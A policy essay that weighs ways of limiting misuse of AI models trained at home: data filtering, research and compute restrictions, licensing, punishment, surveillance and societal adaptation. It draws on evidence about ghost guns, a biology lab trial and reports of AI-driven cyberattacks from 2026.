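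Data filtering removes dangerous material before training, so the model never learns from it. This should make filtering harder to undo, but once the weights are public, anyone with the missing material and enough hardware can try to train the model on it.

How well filtering works probably depends on the subject. Hacking relies heavily on general skill at programming and problem-solving, so a model that never saw material about cyberattacks might still be good at them. Filtering may work better for a narrower subject, such as laboratory work with a particular pathogen, where a model can be good at most other things without the dangerous material.

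All these protections work only if the developer wants to use them. Someone who trains a model from scratch at home chooses the training data and decides whether to teach the model to refuse anything, so data filtering by AI companies doesn't limit what that person's model learns.

A government could still try to keep hazardous datasets away from people training models at home. This is most practical when only a few laboratories hold the data and none has published it, as might be the case for experiments on how genetic changes affect a virus. The laboratories could give access only to researchers they had identified, much as DNA companies check who orders a sequence of concern. This kind of control cannot work for material that is already widely available online. In cybersecurity, restricting data would also hurt defenders, because a description of a software flaw helps people fix it as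 well as exploit it.

### The proposal to restrict research

Barnett's proposed agreement would restrict research into more capable general-purpose AI and into training spread over many small sites. Work on narrow, harmless systems would continue. Barnett thinks governments would need some restriction of this kind to hold back AI for more than a few months.

To enforce it, governments could track the leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Barnett believes that relatively few people can meaningfully advance the frontier, so a country that recruited many of them for a secret programme would probably attract attention. Inspectors would also have to confirm that no such programme existed, which might mean asking for access to classified laboratories.

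The potential gain is much larger than that from hardware controls. On the earlier estimates, a training run of GPT-4's size would fit on one gaming card in about six years if the overall cost falls fourfold a year, or in 3.6 years if it falls tenfold. The table shows how slower progress in methods would change these times, assuming chips keep improving by 49 per cent a year.

| Progress in training methods | Wait if cost now falls 4-fold a year | Wait if cost now falls 10-fold a year |
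|---|---|---|
| Continues at its current pace | 6.0 years | 3.6 years |
| Takes twice as long to deliver each gain | 9.3 years | 6.1 years |
| Stops completely | 20.8 years | 20.8 years |

By comparison, completely halting sales of better cards would delay the same run by nine months to two and a half years. No policy is likely to stop progress in methods completely, but slowing it by half would delay the run longer than halting those sales.

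### How much computing the research needs

If research on training methods needed large clusters, a government could slow it by limiting computing power, without regulating ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined whether it does, using 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Both were leading open-weight models when they appeared, and their developers had described the training in detail. For each improvement, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the number of operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

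About half of the improvements would have been possible under a cap of eight H100 chips, and about half under a cap on total operations set at the amount used to train GPT-2. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a method of dividing a training job among chips, was tested on hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

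Even the cap of eight H100s would not affect most individuals. Eight H100s are about as fast as 40 top gaming cards, judging by their 8-bit ratings. Developing the transformer took about 4×10¹⁹ operations, on hardware with about 1 per cent of the speed the cap would allow. One gaming card could perform that many operations in about three days at the speed assumed earlier for home training.

Counting improvements measures progress only crudely, because some matter far more than others. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gain they measured came from the transformer and the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. A cap that blocked half of the 36 improvements might therefore have blocked much more or much less than half of the progress.

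The estimates of computing could also be too low or too high. Published papers rarely report failed experiments, and other teams often do the large runs that show an idea still helps at scale, so the research took more computing than it appears. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would waste less computing and could run their experiments for longer. The study also leaves out post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

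Compute caps may become more effective as research requires more computation. Among improvements that needed significant computation, the number of operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, half of new improvements will need more than about 1,000 H100s by 2028. A cap at that level might then slow research without affecting small users, but it would still allow any research that needs less. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically and that governments would probably need legal restrictions as well.

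### The case for restricting research

The cost of training falls because people work on lowering it, and companies and governments pay most of those people. A society that thought cheap training was dangerous could stop paying for that work, although forecasts of home training can make it sound inevitable.

Such a policy could work without stopping every hobbyist. If large companies and universities ended their research on general-purpose training, independent researchers would have less money, fewer colleagues and no large runs to test their ideas on. Progress might then slow enough to put the remaining danger decades away. This is plausible if progress depends on many expensive experiments, as the rising cost of the catalogued improvements suggests, but less so if somebody can discover a much more efficient method mainly by thinking.

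Companies could also make a useful start by publishing less. Someone training a model at home depends on published methods and code. Many companies already keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons. Secrecy does not stop these companies from making progress, but it could delay everyone else's use of the results. It would also make outside scrutiny of their models harder, and the delay for any method would end as soon as one company published it.

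### Objections

A US law against publishing training methods would face a serious First Amendment challenge. In *Bernstein*, a professor challenged a rule requiring a government licence to publish his encryption code. A rule requiring approval for papers about AI training would be similar but broader, since it would cover scientific writing as well as code. Blackman argues that the First Amendment also protects the public's right to receive information, so readers could challenge the rule too. The government would cite national security, which was enough to keep the gun-file rule in force in 2016 while the case continued. It is far from certain that national security would justify a permanent ban on a whole field of research.

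Deciding which research to restrict would also be difficult. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation, so an official reading it then could easily have considered it harmless. Many methods that make training cheaper also make models cheaper to run, or help with medical images and weather forecasts. A rule broad enough to cover the important discoveries would also cover much of computer science.

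Researchers could move to a country that had not joined the agreement, or do some of the work on an ordinary computer, where it would look like any other programming. Nuclear controls are only a partly encouraging precedent. Governments watch closely for anyone building a new way to enrich uranium, but physicists can still publish basic research that might one day make enrichment cheaper. In AI, a basic result can be put to use very quickly, because another researcher may need to change only a few lines of code.

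Barnett concedes that restrictions aimed at people would also be far less effective if AI systems could do research themselves. It would no longer matter that only a few people can advance the frontier if anyone with enough chips could run thousands of automated researchers. The leading AI companies are already trying to automate this work, so the restriction would be most useful if governments adopted it soon, before most of them see a need for it.

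Restrictions would also deny the public the benefits of cheaper training. Cheaper training would let hospitals, universities and small companies train models on their own data without depending on a few large suppliers, and each training run would use less electricity. Barnett accepts that restrictions would delay benefits as well as dangers, but thinks they are probably worth it. That judgement depends on how dangerous the models would be and how well society could defend itself. A permanent limit on research is hard to justify if a model mainly finds software flaws that defenders can fix within months, and easier to justify if it could help someone cause a pandemic.

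## Rules that act on people: licences, offences, tracing and surveillance

A restriction on research would affect thousands of people who don't want to build anything dangerous. A government could instead leave research, chips and files unrestricted and regulate what people do with them. Any car can kill a pedestrian, and governments similarly manage that risk mostly by licensing drivers and punishing reckless ones.

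Some rules take effect before any harm occurs. A licence requires people to show qualifications such as competence or a clean record before they start. A ban on making or possessing an object lets the police arrest someone who has not yet used it. Monitoring is meant to detect signs that a person is preparing to do harm. Other rules take effect afterwards, when investigators trace the harm to a person and a court imposes a punishment or orders compensation. These rules prevent harm only if people fear the consequences.

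### How many home-made guns the police find

Home-made guns offer a long record of how such rules perform. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* gives the number of suspected ghost guns that US police recovered and reported each year. Everytown counted 3D-printed guns in 20 US cities, according to WUFT (2025), a Florida broadcaster. New Zealand, which has much stricter gun laws, licenses owners and has kept a national register of guns since 2023. Its figures come from RNZ's *Firearms seizures in 2025* (2026) and New Zealand Police's *Police target illegal 3D printing operation* (2025).

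| Year | Ghost guns reported to ATF | Of these, machine-gun conversion devices | 3D-printed guns, 20 US cities | 3D-printed guns, New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | – | – | – |
| 2018 | 2,648 | – | – | – |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | – | – |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 32 | – |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | – | – |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | – | 2 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | – | – |
| 2024 | – | – | 325 | 42 |
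| 2025 | – | – | – | 87 |

The US total levelled off in 2023, and the number of guns in it probably fell. ATF's total includes conversion devices, which are not guns. Without them, the total fell 11 per cent, from 24,308 in 2022 to 21,674 in 2023. Another table in the same document gives a lower count of these devices, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

Local counts have also fallen. According to The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence, California police recovered 23 per cent fewer ghost guns in 2023 than at the peak in 2021, and Baltimore's count fell from 516 in 2022 to 347 in 2023. New York City's count fell from 436 in 2022 to 293 in 2025. But Kriegstein (2026) reported in *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak* that the city's count had reached 199 by 10 August 2026, up from 168 at the same point a year earlier.

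Printed guns are increasing in both countries, though from a very low level. New Zealand police seized 87 in 2025, which was 1.3 per cent of all the guns they seized. Strict gun laws evidently did not prevent the increase, but nobody knows how large it would have been under looser laws. When the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission assessed home-made guns, it had not attributed any deaths to them. In the United States, ATF links the 92,702 guns in the table to about 1,700 homicides and attempted homicides and 4,100 other violent crimes.

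### What the counts leave out

ATF thinks the increase up to 2023 came partly from more home-made guns and partly from police getting better at recognising them. Only about 55 per cent of US police agencies used its tracing system in 2024, according to the Justice Department, and ATF improved how the system records printed guns only in August that year. Seizures also depend on how hard the police look, so they can seize more guns in a year with more raids even if people make the same number.

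The counts are even harder to interpret when they include parts. Police found five working printed guns when they raided a house in Kaiapoi, New Zealand, in October 2026. Most of the other items were parts, including 50 receivers and 64 springs, according to New Zealand Police's *One before the courts after hundreds of illegal 3D printed firearms, parts* (2026). The Otago Daily Times' *‘Consequences could be devastating’* (2026) reported that police had seized hundreds of 3D-printed guns.

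Britain publishes much less. Parallel Parliament's *Firearms* (2026) quotes a minister telling Parliament that British crime statistics don't record offences with printed guns separately. When somebody asked Greater Manchester Police for yearly figures, the force cited national security and would neither confirm nor deny that it had any.

### Arrests and sentences

Courts have imposed substantial sentences for making guns at home. A Wisconsin man with a previous felony conviction received 46 months for printing guns in his basement. An Ohio man who dealt in home-made guns received 71 months. A New Zealand court imposed three years for attempted manufacture, although police found only parts. In Britain, the National Crime Agency's *Armourer who built 3D printed sub-machine gun jailed for 13 years* reports a sentence of 13 years and eight months.

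A ban on making guns can let the authorities act before anyone fires one, as another British case shows. In July 2021, National Crime Agency officers raided a house in Telford and found a printed gun that its maker could have finished in about 15 minutes. He was later sentenced to four and a half years, according to the UK Defence Journal.

Legislatures are adding more offences of this kind. Virginia banned making, selling or possessing guns without serial numbers in April 2026, and Colorado banned printing guns in May, States Newsroom reported. In February the European Commission proposed that every EU country set maximum sentences of at least five years for possessing illicit guns and eight for making or trafficking them, according to *Mitigating the proliferation of 3D-printed small arms and light weapons* (2026) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

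The chance that someone who makes a gun at home will be prosecuted is hard to estimate. Of the trafficking investigations that ATF began between 2017 and 2021 and had closed by March 2023, 316, or about 3 per cent, involved home-made guns. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Firearms Offenses Section* counts 8,058 people sentenced in federal firearms cases of all kinds in fiscal 2025. Neither figure gives the chance of arrest, because calculating it requires the number of makers the police never found.

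Most of the makers they did find had dealt with other people. Nearly two-thirds of ATF's investigations with a known trafficking method involved selling guns without a licence. Police in the New Zealand case had read messages between the maker and an associate. Someone who trains a model alone at home needs no accomplice or customer, and could publish the result without meeting anyone.

### Evidence on deterrence

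Criminologists generally find that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, as Daniel Nagin concluded in a widely cited 2013 review. This is a problem for laws against home production, which can easily set long sentences but can't make detection likely.

The evidence from guns is more about restricting supply than about punishment. Recoveries of guns made from Polymer80's kits fell by 43 per cent between 2022 and 2024, after regulation and lawsuits against the company (Everytown, 2025). David Pucino, a lawyer at the gun-control group Giffords, told The Trace that kit sales would have held up if most customers had been hobbyists, since hobbyists could still buy a kit after a background check. Sales collapsed, so many buyers apparently wanted to avoid the check, and some gave up when they no longer could. This is evidence that having to identify themselves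 deters some people, so licences might deter them too, but someone training a model at home could avoid getting a licence more easily than a kit buyer could avoid a check at the shop.

*Tracking the Untraceable* (Newman, 2025), a student thesis at Duke University, compared gun homicide rates before and after nine states restricted ghost guns. Newman found a large fall and called this strong evidence that the laws caused it. That seems too confident. Six of the nine states brought in their first such law between October 2021 and June 2022, shortly before gun homicides fell sharply across the country. Newman also expected a larger effect among young people, who can't legally buy a handgun from a dealer, but did not find one. Since most of the laws combined limits on sales with new offences, the study can't show how much of any effect came from the threat of punishment.

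### The case for relying on punishment

William Sack of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, argues that enforcing existing violent-crime laws with prison sentences would deter people better than banning printed guns. The same argument applies to AI. Laws against fraud, hacking and murder apply whichever model the offender used and wherever it came from. They don't restrict honest users or require a list of forbidden computing jobs.

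The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that an offender weighs the gain from a crime against the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it, so the state can deter crime by raising either the penalty or the chance. This approach probably suits most misuse of AI, because most misuse is small and repeated. Someone who runs a fraud with a home-trained model has to commit it many times to make much money. If each fraud carries a 2 per cent chance of arrest, the chance of arrest over 100 frauds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent.

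The police don't get those repeated chances with a catastrophe, and an individual could not pay for the damage. California's law counts a billion dollars of property damage as a catastrophe, and a person with $100,000 could compensate victims for one ten-thousandth of that. Economists call such a person judgment-proof, and this greatly weakens the incentive to take care. If a hobbyist's model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a billion dollars of damage, a precaution that removes the risk is worth up to $10 million to society, but only $1,000 to a hobbyist who can lose no more than $100,000. Compulsory insurance would normally correct this, because the insurer would ask questions and charge for risk, but a hobbyist who trains in private can avoid buying it.

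Punishment also has little effect on people who expect to die in the attack or who want the world to know they did it. UNIDIR counts at least 52 incidents between January 2017 and August 2025 in which extremists had some involvement with 3D-printed guns. Young people may think less about the consequences. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, found at least 80 cases of young people involved with printed guns between 2018 and August 2025. Most people in both groups had probably not planned mass murder, but one person who had might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

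Offenders can also be hard to find. ATF traced only about 1 per cent of the home-made guns that police submitted between 2017 and 2021, according to USAFacts' *Ghost guns sent to the ATF have more than tripled since 2019*. Forensic science may improve on this, since Australian researchers found that some printing plastics have distinctive chemical signatures that could link a gun to a batch of material, but UNIDIR describes such methods as still limited. A file of model weights has no physical material to analyse and may contain nothing that identifies the person who trained it.

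### Mistakes, accomplices and companies

However, offenders make mistakes, and anonymity is hard to maintain. People boast, reuse an account or confide in a friend. Police who raided the house in Kaiapoi found a printer still running. Someone who trains a dangerous model has to keep it secret for the year the run takes and for as long as anyone is investigating afterwards.

Using the model may also expose people who left no trace while training it. Somebody who wants to make a pathogen still has to obtain DNA, equipment and a place to work, and each supplier is a possible witness. A hacker deals with fewer suppliers, but usually needs a way to receive payment.

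Governments can also make companies liable, since they have more to lose than individuals do. New York's police attribute the fall in ghost-gun recoveries to lawsuits against makers and sellers, enforcement, and limits on shipments. A website that hosts model weights could face liability if it kept a dangerous model online after a warning. That would give it a reason to identify uploaders and remove files quickly. Liability would do little about copies that people had already downloaded, and a large website might respond by refusing harmless models as well.

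These replies are fairly convincing for ordinary crime and careless publication, but less so for a single catastrophe, because finding the culprit afterwards doesn't undo it.

### Licensing people who train models

A licence for home training could resemble the amateur radio licence, which requires people to pass a test before they may transmit. The law could make it an offence to use more than a set amount of compute to train a model without a licence. The threshold would at least be clear, and prosecutors would not have to prove what the person meant to do with the model.

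Criminal records would be a poor guide to who should get a licence. Among gun traffickers investigated by ATF whose backgrounds were recorded, 32 per cent were convicted felons, but 29 per cent had no known criminal activity. The main effect of licensing would be to teach well-meaning people to take precautions, which would be of some use because some of the danger comes from carelessness.

Police would also have to find unlicensed training. New Zealand's gun register helps police trace factory-made guns. In one hunting case, four of the six guns they seized were registered to other people. A printed gun never enters the register, and an unlicensed training run would likewise be missing from official records, so police would need some kind of monitoring to find it.

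### Bostrom's easily made weapon

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument for much more monitoring in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). Individuals don't have nuclear weapons because making one takes rare materials and a large industrial effort. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered in the 1930s that anyone could make one at home from common materials. Kembery makes the related point that the kinds of control that can work on AI depend partly on scientific facts nobody chose.

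Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably not survive such a discovery in the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes that their citizens plan in private, countries can't reliably cooperate on global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Among billions of people, a few would use the weapon even if doing so killed them. He hypothesises that if technological progress continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves this condition.

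Bostrom considers restricting technology and changing people's motives, but doubts that either could be a general solution. That leaves extremely effective preventive policing and stronger global governance, so that no country opts out. If a weapon were easy to make, the policing would mean watching nearly everyone. To illustrate what this might require, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. Software would examine the recordings and alert human officers, who could intervene within minutes. He acknowledges that such a system could help a tyrant.

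The argument applies to home-trained models only to the extent that they resemble the imagined weapon. Nobody has shown that any current model would let an untrained person kill millions from a desk. A model supplies instructions or software, and building a biological weapon from instructions takes skill, materials and time. A cyberattack needs much less, but defenders can often repair the damage. A future model that could do most of the work itself would be closer to the imagined weapon.

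It is easier to accept that a few people would want to use such a weapon. Many countries have mass murderers who expect to die, though most have limited aims and many are incompetent. If anyone could use the weapon, incompetence would no longer be a safeguard.

Ordinary policing would fail if the threat were this severe. If there were one serious attempt a year for 50 years and the police stopped 95 per cent of attempts, the chance that they would stop all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. At 99 per cent it is 61 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it is 95 per cent. No police force stops 99.9 per cent of any crime. The calculation assumes that society has no defence once an attempt gets past the police, so better defences would weaken Bostrom's conclusion without any monitoring.

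### Watching ten million computers

Monitoring everyone who might train a dangerous model would be less intrusive than Bostrom's wearable cameras, but it would still mean examining what people do on their own computers. Electricity use is a less direct signal. An RTX 5090 running at its rated power for a year uses about 5,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly half as much as an average US home. An electric car or a heated pool can use as much, so high use would at most justify asking the resident about it. US courts also strongly protect the home. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that police needed a warrant to scan a home with a thermal camera for heat from cannabis lamps.

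If one of ten million owners of capable graphics cards is training a dangerous model, a detector that is wrong once in a thousand cases will almost certainly flag that owner. It will also flag about 10,000 innocent owners, so the chance that any particular flagged person is dangerous is about one in 10,000.

The scheme is still possible. If each case takes an investigator ten hours, the whole list takes 100,000 hours, a year's work for about 60 people. But a single sweep would miss anyone who started the following week. Weekly sweeps, with fresh errors each time, would produce about 520,000 false alarms a year and require some 3,000 investigators. Those investigators would see thousands of false alarms for every real case and would probably become less careful.

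The assumed accuracy is also very optimistic. Even the software that recognises AI training in data centres is wrong about 5 per cent of the time. At that error rate, each sweep would flag 500,000 innocent owners. Recognising dangerous training is also much harder than recognising training in general. A second detector would help only if it made different mistakes, and both would probably flag the biologist with the birdsong model.

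Experience with mass surveillance is not encouraging. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US federal watchdog, reviewed the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2014, after the programme had run for years. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

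A system that can inspect private computing could also expose journalists' sources, medical records and political plans. Its first operators might be careful, but a later government would inherit it. Courts, audits and strict limits on what officials may search for would reduce the danger, though a government intent on abuse could weaken these safeguards. Policymakers should weigh the risk of lasting tyranny against the risk of catastrophe, though nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

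Monitoring in one country would also achieve little if somebody could publish a model from another country. Governments would need to agree on what to look for and share what they found. UNIDIR reports that police units seem to share intelligence about 3D-printed guns only regionally, even though almost no government wants criminals to have such guns.

With a court's permission, police could instead monitor only people they already have some reason to suspect. The same detector would then be far more useful. If tips and other investigations had narrowed the search to 1,000 people, one of them dangerous, it would produce about one false alarm and one correct alarm. Targeted monitoring is also much easier to reconcile with existing law, but it would miss someone who worked alone and never attracted suspicion.

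## Preparing society for capabilities that cannot be withheld

Targeted policing, screening, hardware controls and research restrictions all have gaps, so some people who want to misuse a dangerous model would eventually get one. The harm they could do would depend on how well others had prepared by then, for instance, whether software companies had fixed the flaws the model can find and whether hospitals had enough protective equipment for an epidemic. These preparations also protect against a model that somebody downloaded or stole.

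### Whether a capability stays dangerous

A capability that is dangerous today may no longer be dangerous when individuals can train a model that has it, although the worry about home training assumes it will be. For software attacks, the outcome depends largely on the defenders. Suppose a model can find 1,000 flaws in widely used programs. If the programs' developers run an equally good model first and fix 990 of the flaws, someone who gets the model later will find only ten.

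However, a fix protects only those who install it. If 100,000 organisations use one of the programs and 95 per cent of them install the update within a month, 5,000 are still open to attack, and attackers can study the update for clues to the flaw. New programs also introduce flaws, though their developers can use the same model to check for them before release.

The ability to help make a pathogen would stay dangerous for much longer. Vaccines are the closest equivalent to a software update, but most protect against only one pathogen or a few related ones, and a government can't vaccinate everyone against every virus someone might make. It can stockpile masks and improve disease monitoring, which help against any pathogen, but these limit an outbreak without making people immune.

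### Who meets a danger first

Pilz and colleagues describe access and performance effects that together spread a capability to more people while large developers move further ahead. If training a model with some dangerous capability costs a billion dollars today and the cost falls fourfold a year, a company with $10 million could train one in 3.3 years and an individual with $5,000 in 8.8 years. If the cost falls tenfold a year, they could do so in 2 years and 5.3 years. By then the company that spent a billion dollars will have moved on to better models, which may be dangerous in new ways.

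Large developers usually encounter a dangerous capability first and can warn everyone else. Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time before the capability reaches malicious or careless people. They want governments to require large developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and share what they find. A shorter account of the same work, Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, adds that governments may sometimes want to "buy time" by limiting irresponsible people's access to compute.

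The early warning could fail if the danger comes from a small, specialised model. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth as much as GPT-3. One gaming card could do that much work in about a week. A small laboratory could therefore be the first to build a dangerous biological model, and nobody would have had years to prepare. Large developers can also miss a danger in their own models, since some capabilities become apparent only after wide use.

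The leaders' advantage may shrink as well. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now improves them very little. If finding software flaws has a similar ceiling, a home-trained model could eventually come close to the best one. Large companies could still search more code by running many more copies of their models.

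### GPT-3 as a dated example

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, gives a rough idea of how long the critical period can last, although it was not a dangerous model. Training it cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3 by 2024.

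A tenfold fall in training cost over two years is about 3.2-fold a year. Had that rate continued, training a model equal to GPT-3 would have cost about $5,300 by the first half of 2026, roughly the price of renting as much computing power as one gaming card provides in a year. On these figures, other companies could match GPT-3 within about two years of OpenAI, and an individual could within about six.

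People can get a new capability sooner by downloading a model than by waiting until they can afford to train one, because the best open-weight models trail the frontier by months. Society therefore has only months to prepare for a new capability if companies keep publishing strong models, and years if they stop and nobody steals the weights.

### Using the time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls this interval an adaptation buffer. During it, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Toner accepts that AI could make it much easier to release a new bioweapon or attack critical infrastructure, and that a single attack could kill millions. But Toner argues that trying to keep such models from terrorists indefinitely would fail and would greatly damage freedom.

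A government that wants to monitor the most advanced models can concentrate on the few companies with the largest clusters, but one that wants to keep a fixed capability out of reach has to watch more people every year, because the capability keeps getting cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

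For cybersecurity, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, getting the best AI models into defensive products before attackers have equally good ones, and planning how to recover from a major attack. The suggestions for biology include DNA order screening, vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, stockpiles of protective equipment, and better disease monitoring. Toner offers these as a sketch and claims no expertise in either field.

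Toner accepts some restrictions. Keeping a new model private for months or years lengthens the buffer, and so does forecasting a capability before it appears. Some people who call for non-proliferation want little more than a delay of months or years, so the dispute is partly about how long restrictions should last.

Bernardi and colleagues call these preparations "adaptation", meaning changes in society that reduce the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. They divide a harmful event into three stages (the use of the AI, the initial harm and the wider impact) and look for measures that act before each. The cyberattack examples in the table are theirs, and the epidemic examples are Toner's suggestions sorted into the same stages.

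| Type of measure | Purpose | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Deliberate epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make the harmful use harder or less attractive | International agreements to find and prosecute attackers | Screening of DNA orders |
| Defence | Make the initial harm less likely or smaller | AI tools that find and fix flaws | Stockpiled protective equipment |
| Remedy | Limit the damage that follows | Backup power for hospitals, practised repairs | Rapid production of vaccines and treatments |

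Measures such as stockpiling masks leave people free to use the capability for good purposes, whereas removing virology from a model's training also deprives students and vaccine researchers of its help. Many of these measures would be worth paying for anyway, because hospitals also lose power in storms and most epidemics are natural. A government can therefore justify much of the cost without knowing when home training will become possible.

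### Control of later steps

A model produces advice, designs or code. To do harm with these, a person may still need DNA, equipment, money or access to somebody else's computer, and governments can control those even when everyone has the model.

Suppose an attack takes four steps, and an untrained person has a one-in-ten chance of completing each. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all four is one in 10,000. A model that makes two steps certain raises it to one in 100, and one that makes three steps certain raises it to one in ten. A control on the remaining step can then reduce the risk a great deal, but it has to be much stricter than when the other steps were hard.

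Pilz and colleagues point out that controls on laboratory equipment and DNA synthesis could stop someone from making a pathogen even if the knowledge were widely available. But the new US rules on DNA screening apply only to recipients of federal research funding.

Edward You represented the FBI when the government wrote its first screening guidance. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), he recalls that the officials wanted to know what people were ordering and with what intent, but did much less about intent. That gap becomes more serious if a model can help someone with no scientific training choose what to order.

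Laboratory automation could reduce the need for practical skill. It might also create a new opportunity to screen users, because a company that runs experiments for customers can ask who they are and what the experiment is for. Machines cheap enough to keep at home would let people avoid that screening.

Software attacks involve almost no physical steps because the code itself does the damage. The attacker needs only an internet connection and a vulnerable target. Banks can hinder thieves by delaying suspicious transfers, but this doesn't stop saboteurs, who don't need to receive money. The nearest equivalent to DNA screening is to reduce the number of systems that anyone on the internet can reach.

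### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomised trial of how much current models help with the physical work of biology. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, attempting tasks that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus.

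The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught either group how to do the work. The models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The people judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). That difference could easily be due to chance. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (69 per cent against 55), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from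 0.74 to 2.6.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, those who used AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Written advice may be a poor way to learn work that depends on manual skill and visual judgment.

The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. Its designers had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models are also out of date. Most participants' work relied on models released before July 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available after six weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end.

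More recent assessments are less reassuring. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) concludes that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. It cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds did significantly better with AI help. Results can vary with the task, because writing a good plan and carrying it out in a lab are different skills. Hong and colleagues note that most earlier public studies tested planning or finding information.

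About 6 per cent of participants completed the core tasks, with or without AI. But all the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did simplified tasks one by one instead of a whole project. Someone working at home would first have to obtain the equipment and materials. The trial therefore supports controls on both, but it does not show how much a model from late 2026 would help.

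### The attacks of autumn 2026

Cyberattackers already use AI without training models at home. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were using software originally built to test an organisation's own defences, in which AI agents do much of the work. They combined it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial models.

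The NCSC found that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, so they could find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection within minutes. The agency judged that good security practice, such as installing updates promptly and removing unneeded access, would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

This is good evidence that preparation can work, because ordinary measures stop even attackers with capable models. But the agency could judge only the attacks it knew about, and the attacks nobody has noticed may be the ones that good practice would not have stopped. The current tools are also easy to detect, and the NCSC warned that later ones might be stealthier.

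A week later the NCSC issued a stronger warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours. If open-weight models remain six to seven months behind in this area, as Epoch AI estimated in October, attackers could have similar ability by mid-2027.

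### Too little time

The seven-month lag between closed and open models is long enough to fix a browser but not to replace the old computers in a country's hospitals and water companies. Toner admits that this buffer may prove too short, especially if several new dangers arrive at once or somebody discovers how to make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Vaccines can also take longer than seven months. The first Covid-19 vaccines were exceptionally fast, and they still took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to emergency approval.

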